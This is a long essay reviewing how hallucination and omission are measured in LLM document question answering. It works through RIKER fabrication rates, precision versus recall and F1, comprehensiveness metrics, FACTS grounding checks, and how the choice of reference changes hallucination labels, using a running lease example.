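Shrout and Roig argue that a grader can be certain a fact is absent only if the grader created the documents. That is too strong for a single lease, which a lawyer can read in full, but it is reasonable for a large collection. JV Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (March 2026) is the largest study to create its own documents for grading. It uses a method called RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating).

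RIKER (Roig, 2025, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*) creates the answers before the documents. A program fills a database with made-up people, companies and contract terms, then uses templates to turn the records into documents, without a language model writing any of the text. The documents are leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations, and the same people appear in all three with consistent roles. For each lease, the database records which clauses are present and which are absent.

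The program then generates 12 types of question from the database. Four types ask for a fact from one document, such as the monthly rent. Six require combining documents, for instance to count a landlord's leases. The last two are traps, one asking about people or companies that appear nowhere in the collection and the other about a clause that a particular lease lacks. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of an early termination fee. The right response is "N/A" or an equivalent.

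Shrout and Roig consider the missing clause the more dangerous trap, because the details given alongside the invented value are real. If the tenant's lease had no early exit clause, a model could still make up typical terms, and the answer would look right to anyone who checked only the names and the address.

Scoring is deterministic, so the same output always gets the same score. Each question specifies what form the answer should take. A program then compares the answer with the database, requiring exact matches for names but allowing different number formats and ignoring the order of lists. This avoids the matcher errors that affect fact-by-fact grading. However, RIKER can only grade short answers in a predictable form, so it couldn't grade the two sentences that the tenant received.

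The March 2026 study ran 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and processed 172 billion tokens. It used collections of three lengths and four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and ran each configuration eight times. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions to which a model gave a specific answer instead of saying the information wasn't there.

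| Length of the documents | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B) | 0 |

These figures are best cases, because the study used the temperature and hardware at which each model fabricated least. Even so, the median model at 32,000 tokens fabricated answers to about a quarter of the trap questions. Setting the temperature to zero, the usual advice for factual work, gave the lowest fabrication rate in only 47% of the configurations.

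The effect of length varied more between models than the table shows. GLM 4.5 has the lowest rate in the first two rows but couldn't handle 200,000 tokens, so the last row comes from a different and smaller group of models. Qwen3 Next 80B ran at all three lengths, and its rate rose only from 7.04% to 7.99% and then 10.25%. GLM 4.6 also started at 7.04%, but its rate reached 69.53%.

The 1.19% rate covers only questions that have no answer, so it isn't the share of false facts in ordinary answers. RIKER doesn't test for inventions like the deposit refund in the lease answer, which the model added while answering a question the lease does cover.

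Roig works for Kamiwaza, an AI vendor, and the testing firm Signal65 supplied much of the computing power. The study tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and no closed frontier models such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its most quoted result, that every model fabricates more than 10% of the time at 200,000 tokens, held for about three months. In June 2026, Lewis, an analyst at Signal65, published RIKER results for 91 models, including the closed GPT-5.4. At 200,000 tokens with reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 failed 0.7% of the trap questions and the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B failed 0.3%. Signal65 has since run the test on another closed model, Claude Fable 5.1. These later rounds are joint projects with Kamiwaza, so they update the study but don't independently confirm it.

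Low fabrication rates are still far from universal. Shrout and Roig report rates from under 1% to over 80% at 128,000 tokens. Turning on reasoning cut one model family's rate from above 80% to nearly 3%, so a fabrication rate is hard to interpret without the settings that produced it.

### Incomplete totals and invented answers

The March 2026 study excludes wrong totals from its hallucination figures because they can have causes other than hallucination. It instead reports questions that combine documents as a test of capability. Roig had earlier called errors on such questions failures of synthesis.

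Whether this fits the precision-only view depends on the question. Suppose a landlord has seven tenants and a model asked to list them names six. Everything it states is true, so its precision is 6/6 and the missing name is an omission. But if the model is asked how many tenants the landlord has, "six" is false and misleads the reader as much as an invented number would, and FActScore would count it as an error. The study classifies failures by their likely cause rather than by whether the statement is true, as a precision score does.

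The choice greatly affects how some models look. Qwen3 14B answered 82.84% of the single-document questions correctly but only 43.70% of those that required combining documents. Someone who read only its hallucination figures would miss its main weakness, though the study does report both numbers.

The study's best evidence for separate scores is that models that find facts about equally well can differ widely in how often they invent them. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air answered 91.47% of the single-document questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.18%. On the trap questions, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers 3.37% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B did so 49.50% of the time. The two models would have looked nearly equal on a test that covered only facts in the documents. Shrout and Roig report a similar split among newer models. The best model at finding facts in a single document at 128,000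 tokens invented answers to 27.4% of the trap questions, while models that scored several points lower at finding facts did so on less than 1%.

The study concludes that finding facts and refraining from inventing them are distinct abilities. Its data support this mostly in one direction, since many models were good at finding facts but still often invented them. All seven models with fabrication rates below 10% at 32,000 tokens also answered more than 91% of the single-document questions correctly, so none of them kept its rate low by refusing to answer everything.

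## The case for counting omissions as failures

If precision were the only score, a model could raise it by leaving most of a question unanswered, because precision covers only the facts the model includes in its answer.

Suppose a model has worked out all four terms of the lease, and its chances of being right are 95% for the notice period, 90% for the earliest date, 80% for registered mail and 60% for the fee. If it states all four, its expected precision is 81%. Leaving out the fee raises that to 88%, and stating only the notice period raises it to 95%. Each cut improves the expected score but makes the answer less useful. An answer that contains only one safe fact can score 100%, which is why Santillana argues that precision-only scores reward abstention.

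An answer containing only true facts can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose the model corrects the fee and drops the deposit refund: "The tenant may end the lease early only after month 12, with 90 days' notice and a fee of two months' rent." Its precision is now 3/3. The tenant emails the notice, the landlord rejects it because it didn't come by registered mail, and the 90 days start again, perhaps after the tenant has signed for another flat. Legal texts are full of conditions like this one. *L-FRESco* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found precision-based scores too limited to judge whether such texts are comprehensive, and proposed a recall score for them.

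A score meant to measure whether an answer conveys the facts in the evidence must penalize missing facts as well as false ones. Precision is enough for someone who only wants to know how often a model invents things. But the tenant asked for the terms of an early exit, and an answer with no false statements gets 100% precision whether it includes one, three or all four terms.

Other researchers take the same view of long answers in general. Chen and colleagues call completeness "the missing half of factuality". In *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues check both whether each claim is true and whether the claims together cover the aspects a reader would expect.

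### Is an incomplete answer inconsistent?

Calling an omission an inconsistency, let alone a hallucination, goes further than counting it as a failure. The three-term answer doesn't contradict the lease, and it is consistent by the definition in *TRUE*.

In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) class omission as a kind of hallucination. In one of their examples, a user asks about explorers from Spain, and GPT-4o gives a factually accurate answer that ignores that condition. They call this "intent hallucination". Its two forms are omission, where the model ignores part of the query, and misinterpretation, where it responds to something the query doesn't contain. They measure it by having a language model break the query into separate requirements and check the response against each. On factual questions with several conditions, GPT-4o met every requirement in 49% of its responses, and LLaMA3-70B,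 the best of the seven models tested, did so in 57%, though all seven are now old.

These models, however, omitted part of the question. In the tenant's case, this would be like asking how to leave early without paying a fee and being given the ordinary terms, including the fee. The registered mail answer is different because it addresses the whole question but leaves out part of the evidence. Hao and colleagues give good reason to fail an answer even when every statement in it is true, but they don't show that leaving out a fact is a hallucination.

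*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) treats omission as a separate failure from hallucination, and one that can do as much harm. Keeping the terms separate seems better, because a reader who hears that an answer contains a hallucination will look for a false sentence, and the three-term answer doesn't have one.

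There is still a case for calling an incomplete answer "inconsistent" because of what it implies. Someone who asks how to do something and receives a list of conditions will normally assume the list is complete. On that reading, the three-term answer implies that nothing else is required, which the lease contradicts. The implication disappears if the answer says other conditions apply, or if the tenant asked only about the fee. An omission is therefore an inconsistency when the question calls for a full set of facts, but not merely because the document contains more than the answer.

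Omissions can also mislead when documents conflict. Suppose the lease requires 90 days' notice and a later amendment requires 60. An answer that gives only the 90 days has a precision of 1/1 against the lease, but doesn't mention that the documents disagree. Dejl and colleagues list this kind of one-sided answer as one of the two failures they set out to detect.

### Race strategy and weather forecasts

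The Formula 1 test by Santillana covers 7,253 decisions from 150 races, each with a full list of relevant facts from the timing data. For an "undercut", in which a driver changes tyres before a rival to gain time on the fresh set, the list contains both drivers' pit laps, the move, its outcome and the time gained. Five models received the data and explained a sample of 207 decisions from the 2025 season in English, Spanish and Portuguese. A language model extracted the claims from their explanations, and a program checked them against the data.

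Each cell below gives precision, recall and F1, in that order.

| Model | English | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.88 / 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.46 / 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 / 0.53 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.50 / 0.63 | 0.89 / 0.51 / 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.82 / 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.86 / 0.47 / 0.61 | 0.85 / 0.49 / 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 / 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.85 / 0.45 / 0.59 | 0.86 / 0.48 / 0.62 |
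| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.82 / 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.50 / 0.63 |

Santillana's headline finding, that the most precise model conveys under half of the relevant facts and ranks last by F1, holds only in Portuguese and by narrow margins. Grok 4.3 leads GPT-5.5 on precision there by 0.887 to 0.886, and all five F1 scores lie between 0.61 and 0.65. In English and Spanish, Grok 4.3 ranks first on both precision and F1.

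The table supports the argument better than the headline does. In Spanish, precision ranges only from 0.84 to 0.90, while recall ranges from 0.45 to 0.72. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the lowest precision of the five models but the second-highest F1, because it conveys 72% of the relevant facts, while three of the four models with higher precision convey half or less. A team choosing by precision would have ranked it last over a difference of at most 0.06.

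Two of the models have uneven recall across languages, and some of the unevenness may come from the test setup. Grok 4.3's recall falls from 0.84 in English to 0.46 in Portuguese, and DeepSeek-V3.2's falls from 0.76 to 0.50, while no other model's recall varies by more than 0.08 between languages. Both models ran on the same hosting service, whose content filter blocked 71 of the English prompts.

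Santillana repeated the test with US weather records, 150 per language, which list temperature, wind, chance of precipitation and sky conditions. In English, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision, with 94.5% of its claims correct, but it conveyed only 51% of the facts. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest precision, 86%, but the highest F1, because it conveyed 85% of the facts. It also ranked last on precision and first on F1 in Spanish. Santillana describes the effect as milder than in racing, since a weather record has fewer facts to omit, but the difference between the precision and F1 rankings is clearer here than in the racing results.

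To test whether models omit facts only because nobody asks for them, Santillana repeated the English racing questions with a prompt that asked for every fact the data could support. No model conveyed more than 57% of the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini improved their recall by about 0.1 each, and the other three models got worse. Mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, but that average deserves little weight because most of the fall comes from an odd result for Grok 4.3, which dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. Without that model, mean recall hardly changed. Mean precision rose from 0.84 to 0.87, so a team that looked only at precision would have adopted the new prompt as an improvement.

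These results depend on a list of relevant facts that the models did not help write. In an online discussion of the paper, Santillana agreed with a reader that letting a judge model define those facts would only move the blind spot to the judge, because any fact it overlooked would also be missing from the recall score.

### Three ways to find missing facts

For ordinary documents, Dejl and colleagues let a model draw up the list of relevant facts. They start from a set of texts that they assume contains all the key information for a question, perhaps along with irrelevant details. Each of their three methods sorts the relevant facts in those texts into covered and missing, and the score is:

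comprehensiveness = covered facts / (covered facts + missing facts)

This is fact recall, except that a model chooses the gold facts instead of annotators. Dejl and colleagues contrast it with an earlier formula from Wei and colleagues (2024), which counts the supported facts in an answer and gives full recall once they reach a preset number, K. If K were three, the three-term lease answer would have perfect recall. The earlier formula also cannot identify the missing fact, which is what a developer or a tenant most needs to know.

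The first method builds a graph of entailments. A language model extracts self-contained facts from the answer and the source texts, and rates the relevance of each source fact from 1 to 5. The method drops source facts rated below 3.5. The model then checks pairs of facts, and the method draws an arrow from one fact to another if the first entails the second. It merges facts that entail each other, so a repeated fact counts once. A source fact is covered if a path of arrows leads to it from any fact in the answer.

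The graph can also be used to find the smallest set of missing facts that would complete the answer. Suppose the lease requires notice by registered mail and the landlord's guide for tenants requires notice by mail. The three-term answer omits both requirements, but adding registered mail would cover both, so the method would list only that one. The drawback is the number of checks, since the model has to judge 1,880 possible entailments when there are four facts in the answer and 40 in the texts.

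In the second method, a model writes questions about the content of the texts and the answer under test, such as "How must the tenant send the notice?" It drops irrelevant questions, then answers the rest separately from each text and from that answer. The lease yields the reply "by registered mail" and the tested answer yields none, so that fact is missing. Only replies to the same question need comparing, which saves a lot of work, and the model writes each reply with the surrounding text available.

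The third method gives a language model the question, the texts and the answer in a single prompt, and the model returns a list of covered facts and a list of missing ones.

Dejl and colleagues ran each method with five open-weight models, for 15 combinations in all, and tested them on two collections of conflicting texts. In WikiContradict, each question has two Wikipedia passages that disagree, and labels show whether a response reflects both passages, one or neither. A method's score matched the label if it was exactly 1 when the response reflected both passages, between 0 and 1 when it reflected one, and exactly 0 when it reflected neither. ConflictBank pairs one text that supports a fact with three generated texts that support a conflicting claim. A response that states one side should score 1 against the texts on its side, 0 against the others, and something in between against all four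 together. Because generated texts can be noisy, half of the ConflictBank score depends only on whether the response scores higher against the texts on its side than against the others.

The graph method performed worse than the other two on both collections with all five models. Dejl and colleagues think this is probably because it evaluates each pair of facts without the surrounding text. On WikiContradict, the single prompt performed better than the question method with four models and about the same with the fifth. On ConflictBank, the question method performed better with three models, the single prompt performed better with one, and the two tied with the other. Averaged over both collections, the best single-prompt version matched the labels 85% of the time and the best question version 81%.

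A manual check favored the single prompt more strongly than the automatic test did. Dejl and colleagues took the best version of each method and looked for errors in its lists for 50 WikiContradict responses. The single prompt's lists were fully correct for 88% of the responses, compared with 66% for the question method and 48% for the graph method. The automatic test is coarser. If a response reflects one passage of two, scores of 0.1 and 0.9 both count as a match, so the 85% shows that the method can tell complete, partial and empty answers apart, but not that it counts missing facts accurately. The manual check examined the lists themselves, but on the collection that suited the single prompt best.

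The simplest method, a single prompt, probably did well because the model sees everything at once and there are no earlier steps to introduce mistakes. It was also more sensitive to the choice of model than the other leading method, the question method. Its average match rate had a standard deviation of 0.044 across the five models, against 0.009 for the question method. When Dejl and colleagues read some of its failures on ConflictBank's long texts, they found that it sometimes didn't recognize the same fact in different words. The question method mostly avoided this by asking the same question of both texts.

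Dejl and colleagues then applied the two leading methods to answers to 500 questions from a Reddit forum, each with three web pages as evidence. The prompt asked for comprehensive answers. The most complete model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.83 with the single prompt and 0.71 with the question method. Both methods ranked the same models best and worst, but the 12-point gap for the same answers means that neither score is much use as an absolute measure of completeness. Dejl and colleagues attribute the gap to the question method splitting the texts more finely. They also warn that if the texts contain misinformation, a model can lose marks for leaving it out.

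### Disqualifying answers that avoid the question

A remedy that takes less work is to score answers on unsupported claims and fail those that say too little. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a Google test of 1,719 requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Judge models first decide whether a response sufficiently addresses the request. If it doesn't, it is "ineligible" and counts as inaccurate, even if everything in it is true. The judges then check each claim against the document, and one unsupported claim fails the response.

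Jacovi and colleagues added the first check because a model could otherwise get a high score with short, evasive responses. In one of their examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model responds only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The financial report supports that sentence, but the response gives none of the reasons the user asked for. Google DeepMind (2024) said at the launch that a factually correct response fails if it doesn't properly address the request.

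*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which keeps the same requests and both checks. It replaces the three original judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revises the prompt for the grounding check. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest reported score, 74.2%, ahead of the newer Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%.

The eligibility check rejects nearly empty answers, but it would probably not catch the missing registered mail term. An answer with three of the four terms addresses the tenant's request, and a judge that gives a single yes or no doesn't have to list the terms and look for the fourth. Among eligible answers, the test may even increase the reward for brevity, because every extra claim is another chance to fail. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported by the document, an answer with 20 claims passes about 67% of the time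 and one with 10 claims about 82%, so a model scores best with the shortest answer that the judges will accept as eligible.

The same suite's test of questions about images is stricter. Human annotators list the facts that a satisfactory answer needs, and a judge decides separately whether the response covers them and whether it contradicts anything. A response has to pass both checks. GPT-5 mini avoided contradictions most often, in 65.1% of responses, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came fifth, at 58.8%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the required facts more often than GPT-5 mini and came first overall, with 46.9% to GPT-5 mini's 41.5%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the exact order is uncertain. When Cheng and colleagues validated the coverage check against human ratings, they set the cutoff at half of the required facts, which the three-term lease answer would easily clear.

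### Does counting omissions reward long answers?

Recall alone rewards a model for including every claim it can generate to avoid omissions, but F1 and the consistency rate don't, because unsupported additions lower precision. The original lease answer had an F1 of 0.5. Adding the registered mail term raises it to 0.67, while adding another invented fact lowers it to 0.44.

In Santillana's results, models that had to summarize whole races instead of explaining one decision wrote a lot that the data couldn't confirm. DeepSeek-V3.2's summaries had a recall of 0.42 and a precision of only 0.49. Complete answers don't have to be long. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, made 7.0 claims per explanation and had a recall of 0.67. After further training on explanations generated from templates, it made 5.6 claims per explanation and had a recall of 0.97. This isn't evidence of general skill, because the model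 had largely learned to copy the templates.

Padding is a more serious worry when the added facts are true. Suppose the model answers the tenant by copying out the entire lease, which contains 400 facts. The lease supports all of them, and they include the four gold facts, so precision and recall are both 100%. If the grader instead matches the answer's facts one-to-one with the four gold facts, precision is 4/400 and F1 is about 0.02. A metric that counts omissions therefore resists padding only if it also penalizes irrelevant facts.

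F1 also tolerates more guessing than a tenant would want. With C consistent facts, A facts in the answer and G gold facts, F1 is 2C / (A + G). Suppose the model adds a fact that has a probability p of matching a gold fact it hasn't yet conveyed. The expected F1 becomes:

2(C + p) / (A + G + 1)

Adding a guess raises the expected F1 whenever its probability of being right, p, is greater than C / (A + G), which is half the current F1. For the original lease answer, this threshold is 25%, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth adding. Under precision alone, the same guess would need a better than 50% chance. Counting omissions therefore removes the reward for leaving facts out but introduces one for weak guesses, at least in answers that are already poor.

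The penalty for additions also applies only to claims that the extractor detects. In one racing explanation, a model identified the teammate a driver was protecting as Max Verstappen and added a swing in the title fight, though neither detail was in its input data. Santillana's extractor looks only for set types of claim, such as pit laps and finishing positions, so it missed both inventions and the explanation got a perfect precision score.

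## Whether a fact missing from the gold evidence is a hallucination

The lease answer ends with the claim that the landlord refunds the deposit within 14 days. The gold clause doesn't mention deposits, so the claim has counted as hallucinated up to now. But a grader could also check the claim against the whole lease, or check whether the landlord really has to refund the deposit within 14 days, whatever the lease says.

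### One claim and three references

The table shows how the label depends on the reference in three possible situations.

| Situation | Checked against the gold clause | Checked against the whole lease | Checked against the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another clause of the lease promises a refund within 14 days | unsupported | supported | true |
| The lease is silent, but local law requires a refund within 14 days | unsupported | unsupported | true |
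| The lease is silent, and local law allows 30 days | unsupported | unsupported | false |

The answer is the same in all nine cells, but its fact precision is 3/4 where the claim is supported or true and 2/4 elsewhere.

The first situation can easily arise without anyone making a mistake. The tenant asked about leaving early, so the annotator marked the early exit clause and had no reason to mark a deposit clause on another page. Grading against the whole lease can also lead to a more severe label. If the deposit clause promised a refund within 30 days, the grader would change "unsupported" to "contradicted".

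Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every test of hallucination relies on three assumptions its designers should state: a reference world that settles what is true, a view (the part of that world the model can see), and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. In their opening example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general knowledge questions might not, because it is true.

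The view also matters for the lease. Suppose another clause promises a refund within 14 days, but the system gave the model only the early exit clause. The claim is then right about the lease, but the model can't have got it from the lease. It either was right by chance or repeated a common rule, and it might make the same claim about a lease with different terms. The conflict policy would matter if the lease promised a refund within 14 days and the law required one within 10.

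Part of the confusion comes from the history of the word. As Liu and colleagues recount, researchers first used "hallucination" for machine translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on summaries then extended it to anything the source didn't support, even if it was true. As models improved, many researchers began using it for false statements about the world. Liu and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated only if the reference shows it to be false, and label it "unknown" if the reference doesn't show whether it's true. A grader who followed them and used only a lease that didn't mention deposits would label the 14 days "unknown", whereas *TRUE* would fail the answer because the claim is unsupported.

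### Two criteria for the same label

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, turn the disagreement into two definitions. Each gives one label to a whole answer:

- *Reference faithfulness*: the answer is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support.
- *Factual correctness*: the answer is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that the reference contradicts, or at least one specific, checkable claim that is false.

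The two criteria often agree. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris", then "Paris" passes both and "Lyon" fails both. "Paris, founded in 1887" also fails both, because the date is wrong and the reference doesn't support it. The criteria disagree when a correct answer adds something true that the reference doesn't contain. Suppose the model corrects the fee in the lease answer, and local law does require a refund within 14 days. Checked against the lease, the answer is hallucinated under the first criterion but not under the second.

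By these definitions, the two criteria also give different results for vague additions. The sentence "Landlords are usually quick to refund deposits" fails the first criterion because the lease doesn't support it, but passes the second because it contains nothing specific enough to check.

### What the choice did to seven judges

To measure the effect, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three general knowledge datasets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA) and had three small models answer each one. A human annotator labeled all 900 answers for factual correctness, consulting outside sources where the reference answer wasn't enough. A second annotator labeled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 271. Seven language models then judged the same answers, first with instructions to assess faithfulness to the reference answer and then to assess factual correctness.

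The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two annotators reached 0.81.

GPT-5.4 showed the largest change on Llama-3-8B's 300 answers. The human annotator labeled 134 of them as hallucinated. Under reference faithfulness, GPT-5.4 labeled 243 as hallucinated and agreed with the annotator on 189 of the 300, or 63%. Random labeling at those rates would give about 46.7% agreement, so kappa is (0.630 − 0.467) / (1 − 0.467), or 0.306. Under factual correctness, GPT-5.4 labeled 141 answers as hallucinated, agreed with the annotator on 89%, and reached a kappa of 0.779, close to the agreement between the two people.

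The table gives the results of all seven judges on Llama-3-8B's answers. A false alarm is an answer that the judge called hallucinated and the annotator did not, and a miss is the reverse. In each cell, the first figure is for reference faithfulness and the second for factual correctness.

| Judge | Kappa | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 110 → 20 | 1 → 13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 70 → 15 | 3 → 21 |
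| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 → 0.655 | 58 → 23 | 13 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 27 → 17 | 16 → 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 → 0.591 | 52 → 23 | 14 → 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 96 → 42 | 12 → 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 59 → 13 | 36 → 85 |

False alarms fell for every judge, but misses rose. When Llama-3-8B judged its own answers, the extra misses outweighed the drop in false alarms. Its agreement also fell on Mistral-7B's answers.

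Claude Opus 4.7's results hardly changed. The first set of instructions defined any unsupported claim as a hallucination and told judges not to use outside knowledge, yet Claude already agreed well with a human annotator who labeled factual correctness. It seems to have applied the rule leniently, which helped it here, but a team that wanted strict labels might get them more reliably from GPT-5.4. The study didn't test this, because nobody labeled the answers by hand under the strict criterion.

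The instructions for factual correctness were also longer and laid out as a decision tree, which could have helped by itself. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a short and a long version for each criterion and gave all four to GPT-5-mini. Kappa depended mainly on the criterion, and longer instructions hardly helped. Over all 900 answers, kappa was 0.41 with the short version and 0.31 with the long version for reference faithfulness, and 0.71 and 0.74 for factual correctness.

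They also tested whether the additions were causing the false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol shortened 140 answers that both annotators had passed, deleting everything except the core answer without adding or changing a word. Human checkers rejected two of the shortened answers, which left 138 pairs. GPT-5-mini then judged both versions under reference faithfulness. It labeled 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%) hallucinated. In one case, the reference was "Melbourne" and the model had answered that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, the capital of the state of Victoria. GPT-5-mini labeled the full sentence hallucinated but passed the shortened version.

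The additions therefore account for more than half of these false alarms. Some of the others weren't really factual claims, such as a model's remarks about being an AI.

The effect is probably larger here than for the lease, because a reference of one or two words supports almost nothing beyond itself and so covers much less of a normal answer than a clause with four terms does.

### When answers must rest on the documents

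Valjakka and colleagues criticize only tests meant to measure factual correctness. They accept that faithfulness to the reference is often the right target when a model summarizes a text or answers from supplied documents. Their "false alarms" are errors only by their annotators' standard.

The strict criterion is reasonable for document question answering. If a tenant asks about a lease and the model adds a rule from local law, the tenant can't find the rule in the lease and may not realize it came from elsewhere. The rule may also be out of date or belong to another jurisdiction, and checking it takes legal research rather than just reading the lease.

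Much can depend on applying the strict criterion consistently, as a medical example shows. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) tested models for an assistant that answers questions from nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. Each model received up to three guideline passages per question. Ren counted contradictions and unsupported clinical claims as hallucinations, but not omissions or refusals. One model first flagged suspicious answers, and GPT-5 then sorted these by type of error. By this method, Qwen3.5-397B hallucinated in 29 of 2,989 answers (0.97%) in one setting.

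Ren also estimated how many hallucinations the first model had missed by giving GPT-5 a sample of 50 answers that the first model had passed. Scaled up to all the answers, the result was a hallucination rate of 96.0%. GPT-5 had counted sound clinical detail as unsupported because it wasn't in the three passages, and Qwen wrote the longest answers. Ren rejects the 96.0%, arguing that it measures length instead of faithfulness. The figure is certainly useless as a measure of danger to patients, but Ren defines an unsupported addition as a clinical claim that goes beyond the passages, and sound extra detail fits that definition. The 0.97% is low partly because the first model let such detail through, so it reflects a more lenient criterion than Ren's definition.

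Counting only contradictions would avoid this problem, but without a separate check on truth, it would let through invented claims about anything the documents don't mention. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared five ways of finding passages for 250 biomedical questions. They describe their faithfulness score as a check that the passages support every claim, but explain in a note that the software looks for contradictions. Answers written with passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902. Answers written without passages scored 0.978, because there was nothing for them to contradict. Factual correctness, as Valjakka and colleagues define it, avoids this by also failing claims that are false.

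### When the same fact is in several places

A team that uses the document as its reference can still grade citations incorrectly if the gold evidence covers only part of what the document says. Suppose the lease repeats the 90 days' notice in a summary on its last page. The annotator marks only the clause, and the model cites the summary page. Both the answer and the citation are correct, but a grader who accepts only the marked clause will reject the citation.

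Business documents often repeat the same facts. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, split four collections into facts and counted how many also appeared in a different passage. The share was 63.2% for company financial filings, 49.7% for patents, 25.1% for US federal law and 1.4% for general Wikipedia articles. Methods developed on Wikipedia questions may therefore work badly on the documents that companies use.

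Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the effect on two existing tests of long documents with charts and tables, using 220 questions from MMLongBench-Doc and 200 from MMDocRAG. For each fact a question required, they looked for every place that established it on its own. A strict copy had to give the same value for the same thing, so "about a third" did not count as a copy of "33%". In one report, the gold evidence for the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections, 92%, is only a chart on page 7, but the figure also appears in a sentence on that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

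In the main MMLongBench-Doc sample, 19.5% of the questions had a strict copy outside the gold evidence. In MMDocRAG, where a model chooses from 15 candidate passages and images, an unmarked candidate was enough to establish a required fact in 28.1% of the questions. A language model annotated the questions, and two people independently reviewed 60 of them. They mostly confirmed the copies it had found, but in each test they also found copies in 2 of the 15 questions it had labeled as having none. Correcting for this would raise both rates to roughly a third, although 15 questions per test is a very small sample to base a correction on.

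These copies distorted three kinds of score:

- **Finding the right page.** On 46 questions with a copy on another page, accepting only the gold page understated the success of four search methods by 13 to 24 percentage points. Over all 208 questions, the gap was only 3 to 5 points.
- **Citing the right evidence.** Giving credit for copies reversed the order of 11.4% of the pairs among the 65 better systems on MMDocRAG. GPT-4.1 stayed first, but a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B rose from 20th to 4th. The original score had favored systems that cited every copy over those that cited one sufficient source.
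- **Testing whether an answer depends on the document.** In this test, a researcher covers the gold region and asks the question again. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers survived this but failed once the researchers had covered every known copy too. Someone who covered only the gold region could wrongly conclude that the model hadn't needed the document.

Yuan and colleagues did not score the facts in answers, so their results apply only partly here. A matcher that checks "90 days" against the gold clause will find support for it even if the model read the figure in the summary. An exact copy therefore doesn't lower fact precision, but it matters when the score also requires a citation, as DocScope's does. To check DocScope's gold evidence, Feng and colleagues had people look for pages that the annotators had missed. They separated pages with indispensable evidence from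 pages that only duplicated it, and found that missing indispensable pages were rare. This is reassuring about the gold facts, but a model that cites a duplicate page would still seem to lose the point.

Errors in marking the gold evidence do more direct harm to fact scores, because a grader who trusts a wrong marking would call a correct answer unsupported. Yuan and colleagues found that the gold pages were wrong in 12 of the 220 MMLongBench-Doc questions, for example because someone had confused the printed page number with the position in the file. In 9 of 196 MMDocRAG questions, only candidates outside the gold evidence supported a required fact.

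### What a benchmark has to declare

Readers can interpret a consistency rate only if the paper states what answers were checked against and how it counted duplicates and true facts missing from the gold evidence.

*WinSyn* (2026), a method for testing question answering on company documents, gives its judge clearer instructions than most. The reference is the passages the system retrieved, and the score measures support in those passages, not correctness. The judge counts common knowledge as supported and gives half credit for partial support. The instructions still leave gaps. It is common knowledge that landlords refund deposits, but not that they do so within 14 days. The instructions also include no label for a contradiction, so a judge might give the false fee half credit because the clause contains related evidence.

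Giving true additions their own label preserves more information than marking them right or wrong. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of labeled summaries, calls an addition "benign" if the source doesn't support it but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, and a reader would find it acceptable. A deposit rule that is true by law would probably be benign, while a false one would be "unwanted". A team that cares only about the lease can count both as failures, and one that cares about harm can count only the false rule.

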